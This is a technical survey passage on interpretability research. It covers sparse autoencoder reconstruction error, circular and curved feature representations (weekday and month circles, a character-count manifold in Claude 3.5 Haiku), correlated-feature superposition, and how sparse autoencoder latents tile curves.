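Dense information may also be in the part of the activations that a sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied this error, e = h − ĥ, in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a matrix Q so that Qh came as close as possible to e, and tested it on new activations. Qh explained 15% to 72% of the error's variance, depending on the autoencoder. A linear readout of h explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length.

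Engels and colleagues call Qh the linear error and the remainder the nonlinear error. In the middle layers of the Gemma models, wider dictionaries had less linear error, while the nonlinear error stayed about the same for a given number of active latents. This suggests that the linear error contains features that a larger dictionary would learn. When they extrapolated the trend, however, some linear error remained even for very wide dictionaries. They suggest that certain subspaces are hard to learn, and that a small dense channel alongside the sparse latents might capture them, but they did not test this.

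Linear predictability alone cannot tell dense information from sparse. Suppose the dictionary lacks one feature whose direction w has length 1 and is perpendicular to all the others. The error is then

e = fw = w⟨w, h⟩,

which is an exact linear function of h whether the feature is active on 1% of inputs or on all of them.

A linear readout can predict the squared length of the error caused by an on-off feature, because the square of the feature's value rises and falls with the value itself. For a dense feature spread evenly around zero, the square is uncorrelated with the value. The high scores for predicting squared length therefore suggest that the error doesn't come mainly from a few such features. It could still include many of them, because their total length would be nearly constant and would hardly affect the score.

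Sparse autoencoders are particularly likely to miss dense information that is spread thinly. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) models activations as one stable direction plus normally distributed variation over many perpendicular directions. If the variation has an average squared length of 1 and covers 100 directions, its typical size along each is 0.1. A latent with a threshold of 0.3 would then be active on about 0.1% of inputs. Nearly all the variation would end up in the error, and most of it would be linearly predictable.

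Missing sparse features are another possible source of linear error. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) argue that an autoencoder trained on broad text uses its limited latents for frequent, general patterns. Their autoencoders trained only on medical text explained up to 20% more variance. So at least part of the linear error is probably specialised features that an autoencoder trained on broad text has no room for.

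### A small dense subspace with sparse directions

These results suggest describing the activations as a sum of two parts:

h ≈ c + Du + Vz.

Here u is a short list of r numbers that can be positive or negative on every input, and D gives their directions. As before, V is the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder, z is its activations, and c is a bias. With r = 0, the model is an ordinary sparse autoencoder, and without the Vz term it is a linear autoencoder, which keeps the principal subspace when optimally trained.

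For layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, combining a sparse description with a dense one looks better than using either alone. A purely sparse description has to use active latents for the dense part on nearly every token. Roughly 105 dense latents are each active on more than 10% of tokens, so on average more than ten of them are active per token. That would be over a sixth of the total in a dictionary limited to 60 active latents per token. A purely dense description has at most 2,304 perpendicular directions and cannot separate sparse features that overlap. The retraining experiment also suggests that the dense part is small, because few dense latents appeared after the directions of about a hundred latents were removed.

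As in a linear autoencoder, the reconstruction would not determine the individual directions in D. This kind of ambiguity appeared in the workshop paper's experiments, where training from different random starts gave nearly the same dense subspace but different dense latents within it. Interpreting a single direction therefore requires other evidence, such as a correlation with position or an experiment on the model's uncertainty.

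Sun and colleagues and Engels and colleagues both suggest combined models of this kind, but neither group trained one. Engels and colleagues also cite earlier work by Tasissa and colleagues on simultaneous dense and sparse coding. A fair test would have to count the r dense numbers towards the total allowed per token, because extra unrestricted directions can only improve the fit. If r is too small, dense information stays in the sparse latents or the error, and if it is too large, D can absorb sparse features that are frequent or strong.

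## Features that fill a plane or a curve

Under the linear representation hypothesis, each feature is represented by one direction and one number. Days of the week fit this poorly, because Monday is as close to Sunday as it is to Tuesday, and no arrangement of seven days along a line keeps every day next to both of its neighbours. Arranging them in a circle does, but a circle takes up two dimensions.

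### Circles of weekdays and months

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, let a feature fᵢ be a short list of numbers. The hidden code is then

h = W₁f₁ + W₂f₂ + W₃f₃ + …,

where the columns of Wᵢ span a small subspace for feature i. Any two ordinary features could be bundled into one two-dimensional feature this way, so the definition needs a test for real ones. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits its coordinates into two groups that are either statistically independent or a mixture, meaning roughly that the two groups are never active together. Latitude and longitude are their example of independent parts, and a one-hot code for dog breeds is their example of a mixture. A feature that cannot be split in either way is irreducible.

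A circle passes both parts of the test. If we know one coordinate of a point on the circle, the other has at most two possible values, so the coordinates are not independent. A straight line meets the circle in at most two points, so each coordinate is zero at no more than two points, however we rotate and shift the axes.

Real activations are never this clean, so Engels and colleagues use two scores. The first is the smallest amount of information the coordinates share under any rotation. The second is the largest fraction of points close to a single line, or to a flat subspace if the feature has more dimensions. For seven equally frequent days at the corners of a heptagon, that fraction is two in seven, or 29%. If each day instead had its own direction, perpendicular to the others, any one coordinate would be zero for six of the seven days, so the fraction would be 86%.

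To find candidates, Engels and colleagues grouped the latents of sparse autoencoders by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions. They then reconstructed the activations from one group at a time and looked at the principal components. In GPT-2 small, three groups contained the weekdays, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each in order around a circle. Out of 1,000 groups, these ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a combination of the two scores. The circles usually appeared in the second and third components, while the first measured intensity, so the full shape is closer to a cone. Mistral 7B also had circles for weekdays and months. They found few other interpretable examples and could not tell whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

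### Whether the model uses the circle

A model could contain a circle without using it. Engels and colleagues therefore gave models 49 questions of the form "Two days from Monday is" and 144 similar ones about months. Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125 correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10, about as many as guessing would give, although it has the circles.

For the two larger models, the researchers fitted a linear map from the top five principal components at the starting day's token to a circle. They then moved the activation to another day's point on the circle and set everything outside the plane to its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's whole activation vector at that token. For points inside and outside the circle in Mistral, the answer depended mainly on the angle. The plane therefore contains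 enough information for later layers to compute the answer from the right starting day.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B adds weekdays and months as ordinary numbers rather than by rotating a point around the circle. For "six months after August", it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. The same 28 neurons in layer 18 do the addition for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the activations from a month question into an ordinary addition prompt, the model output the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and it never output a month. Sums of 9 and 21 gave different numbers, although both mean September.

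The timing also fits this account. The answer can be read from the final token by layer 18, but a circle for it appears there only in layers 22 to 25. In this model, the circle stores the month at the start and the end of the calculation, and the addition happens in another code. Feucht and colleagues did not test Mistral, which might work differently.

### A character count along a curve

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, give stronger evidence that a model computes with a curved code. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens, not characters, so it has to work out how long the current line is, infer the limit from earlier lines, and check whether the next word fits. In one prompt, lines hold 50 characters, the current one has 42, and "aluminum" with its space and full stop needs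 ten more. The model correctly predicts a line break, but continues the line when the next word is "tin".

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activation vectors after layer 2 for each character count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions contained 95% of the variance among these averages, which formed a twisting curve similar to a helix. A linear probe still predicted the count with an R² of 0.985. As with the probe for "red" in a local code, this shows that the count can be decoded, but not that one direction represents it.

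Storing a count along a single direction would have two drawbacks. With 150 evenly spaced values, the largest would be 150 times as far from zero as the smallest, and the model's normalisation steps, which rescale each vector, would blur the differences between values. Comparing two numbers would also be hard, because an attention head, the component that brings in information from earlier tokens, selects tokens using an inner product. If the count i and the line width k were each a single number, that product would be proportional to ik, which does not peak at any particular distance from the limit.

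On a circle, the comparison is easy. Put count i at angle iα and width k at angle kα, and let the head rotate the counts by a further sα. The inner product is then

cos((k − i − s)α),

which is largest when exactly s characters remain. One slow circle gives a blunt peak, however. At 2° per character, being ten characters off lowers the product only from 1 to 0.94. If we add a second circle that turns at 12° per character and average the two, ten characters off gives 0.22, but 30 characters off gives 0.75, because the fast circle has come round again. The curve in Claude has a similar rebound, called ringing. Vectors for nearby counts are similar, those further apart have negative cosine similarities, and those further still have positive ones again. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes that similarity reflects the distance between values, but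 only locally, which allows for such a rebound.

Some of the model's attention heads compare the character count with the line width. Before a head applies its weights, the vectors for counts and line widths have cosine similarities of at most about 0.25. Afterwards, each count's vector lines up almost perfectly with the vector for a slightly larger width. Several heads use different offsets, because a single head would respond about equally to 5 and 17 remaining characters. Near the end of the model, the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a plane can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real data, ranking cases by their position relative to this plane put a random case with a line break above a random case without one 91% of the time.

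Gurnee and colleagues also changed the code directly. Removing the counting subspace hurt predictions mainly where the next token was a line break, and replacing the six-dimensional position for one count with that for another changed whether the model broke the line. Some of the counting heads also respond to "@@", a marker used in listings of code changes, so the researchers predicted that inserting it into ordinary text would cause a mistake. It drew those heads away from the previous line break and disrupted the prediction, while most of 180 other two-character strings had only a moderate effect. These results come from one model on one task that it performs very well. The researchers could also label every input with its true count, and a curve for a vaguer quantity would be much harder to check.

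### When overlap helps reconstruction

Independent sparse features spread apart in the toy model because any overlap between them causes errors. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) shows that correlated features can benefit from overlapping, and that this alone can arrange them in circles.

Suppose one hidden unit has to store the words "December" and "Christmas". They appear together in 8% of texts, and each appears alone in 1%. The table compares two choices of weights in the toy model without biases, one giving both words 1/√2 and the other giving them 1 and −1.

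| Words present | Probability | Output, same direction | Squared error | Output, opposite directions | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.90 | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Both | 0.08 | (1, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) | 2 |
| One | 0.02 | (½, ½) | ½ | Correct | 0 |

The average error is 0.01 for the shared direction and 0.16 for the opposite pair. If the words were equally frequent but independent, the opposite pair would have the lower error, at 0.016 compared with 0.082. The shared direction also needs smaller weights, with squares that add up to 1 instead of 2.

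The same reasoning works for many features. If m principal components account for all the variation in d features, a linear autoencoder with m hidden units reproduces every feature exactly. The signal ‖wᵢ‖²fᵢ and the interference then add up to fᵢ, so the interference must equal

(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)fᵢ,

which is just what the signal lacks. Prieto and colleagues call this linear superposition. It does not break the rule that a linear readout can recover at most m freely varying features, because these features do not vary freely. The squared weights add up to m, against about d if every feature has a direction of length 1. Weight decay and a narrow layer therefore both favour this solution.

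For features with a cyclic order, such as the months of the year, the solution is a circle. If the correlation between two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year, the principal directions are waves around the calendar. The slowest pair gives month k the coordinates cos(30°k) and sin(30°k). A layer that keeps this pair places the months in order around a circle without being given their order.

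Prieto and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 12 on-off features. For each sample, they picked a point on the circle and made features near that point more likely to be on. With fewer than six hidden units, a ReLU autoencoder learned the circular arrangement. With six to ten, it arranged the features in opposite pairs instead, which takes only six units. With 12, each feature had its own dimension and the circular arrangement disappeared.

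They then trained the same kind of network on real text. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a Wikipedia passage. With 1,000 hidden units, the month directions formed a circle, and "Christmas" and "summer" pointed towards the months they occur with. A linear readout recovered the months with an R² of 0.98. With 200 hidden units, words with related meanings formed clusters, which faded at 800 units but returned with weight decay. Language models have similar circles and clusters. In the one-layer transformer, for example, related latents have similar directions.

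The network still relied on the ReLU. It barely reconstructed "Beatles" when that was the only word present, but the surrounding words improved the result in 81% of the passages that contained it. When those other words appeared without "Beatles", a negative bias and the ReLU suppressed the false signals. Even words with an R² below 0.3 fell into sensible clusters, so a tidy arrangement does not mean that the network stores a word well.

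### One feature with two dimensions, or twelve with one

A circle of points representing the months can be a single feature whose value is an angle, or twelve features that overlap because of how the month names occur together. A plot looks the same either way, but the two interpretations predict different results when researchers change the network or its data.

| Change | One feature with an angle | Twelve correlated features |
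|---|---|---|
| Widen the layer | The circle remains if the task needs the angle | The months move towards perpendicular directions |
| Remove the correlations from the data | The circle remains if the task needs the angle | The circle disappears |
| Keep only the plane | The model can still compute with the month | Some information about which months are present is lost |
| Move partway between two months | An intermediate value, if the feature is continuous | No meaningful value |

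Prieto and colleagues demonstrated the first reading in a network that judged the relative position of two US cities. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so there were no correlations to exploit, yet linear probes recovered a map of the country, even for cities they had not been fitted on. Keeping only the coordinates the probes found lowered the network's accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing them lowered it to 22%.

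The evidence from language models is mixed. Engels and colleagues' experiment with the plane favours a two-dimensional feature, since the plane alone determined which day the model started from. They also found that "very early on Monday" shifted Monday's point towards Sunday, as expected if the angle were continuous. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced the shift in Llama-3.1-8B but found it small. Clock times moved a day's point by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved the point about as far as clock times did. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour for a train by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push outside the plane changed it by more than an hour.

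When Gupta and colleagues moved an activation steadily around the circle in an early layer, the model's output also changed in steps, with little change near each day and rapid change between days. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) had reported smooth changes, but Gupta and colleagues found them only when they moved the activation in a late layer, close to the output. When a prompt was ambiguous between two days, the activation moved towards the centre of the circle instead of along the arc. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the circle consists of seven separate states. They caution that weekdays are themselves discrete, so a quantity such as colour might behave differently. Engels and colleagues' definition does not require a feature to be continuous.

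Indirect links between words complicate the test of removing correlations. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derived the month circle from the same kind of cyclic pattern in word counts. But the circle remained when they removed every sentence in which two months occur together. They attribute this to a hidden variable that also affects how the months occur with other words. That variable could be the season, since "snow" occurs with both December and January and so links them even when they never share a sentence. To remove the correlations, an experimenter would have to remove these indirect links too.

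Both readings can also be right, because one is about how a circle forms and the other is about how the model uses it. For weekdays, text statistics probably explain the arrangement, and later layers read the day from the plane without using the arcs between days. The character count looks more like a single quantity, because a line has only one length at a time and the attention heads use the distances along the curve.

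### How latents cover a curve

A sparse autoencoder has only straight directions with nonnegative activations, so it has to build a curve from pieces. Take points spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, and n latents whose directions are evenly spaced around it. If the two nearest latents reconstruct each point exactly, their activations add up on average to

(2/δ) tan(δ/2),

where δ = 2π/n is the angle between neighbouring latents in radians.

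| Latents | Arc on which each is active | Average total activation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 180° | 1.27 |
| 8 | 90° | 1.05 |
| 24 | 30° | 1.01 |

The L1 penalty therefore keeps falling as more latents share the circle, though by less each time. A ReLU encoder can only approximate these activations for 8 and 24 latents, but trained autoencoders behave similarly. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025), autoencoders with 4, 8 and 24 latents covered a circle with arcs, and finer coverage lowered the loss slightly. The paper warns that a dictionary may use latents for this instead of for rarer features. Covering a curve this way is a form of feature splitting.

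Claude's counting curve shows the same pattern. Ten latents cover the curve, usually with two or three active at a time. One responds to counts from about 35 to 55, and the next responds to counts from about 45 to 65. Counting the latents would give ten features, although the model tracks only one quantity. Someone who inspected a single latent would see a detector for medium-length lines and might miss the curve. Gurnee and colleagues regard the latents and the curve as equivalent descriptions apart from reconstruction error, but the curve makes it much simpler to explain how the model compares the count with the line width.

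In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) tested what determines how a dictionary divides such shapes. They trained autoencoders with 512 latents on mixtures of known curves and surfaces in 128 dimensions. When about four latents could be active at once, a small fixed group tended to span each shape's subspace, and the whole group was active at every point on the shape. With fewer active latents, each shape was split among unrelated groups. With more, many redundant latents were active at each point and none was specific. Autoencoders trained on language models fell between these cases, with some latents covering narrow stretches of a shape and others overlapping broadly.

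Many different coverings reconstruct a curve about equally well, which may be one reason latents change between training runs. Single latents are also poorly suited to changing a model's behaviour, because increasing one moves the activation off the curve. To recover the whole shape, researchers have to find all the latents that cover it. Engels and colleagues grouped latents by direction, but this can separate latents on opposite sides of a circle, which point in opposite directions. Bhalla and colleagues instead looked for latents that are active together more or less often than chance would predict. On their artificial data, the groups matched the known shapes. The grouping is less reliable in language models, because some latents respond to several things at once.
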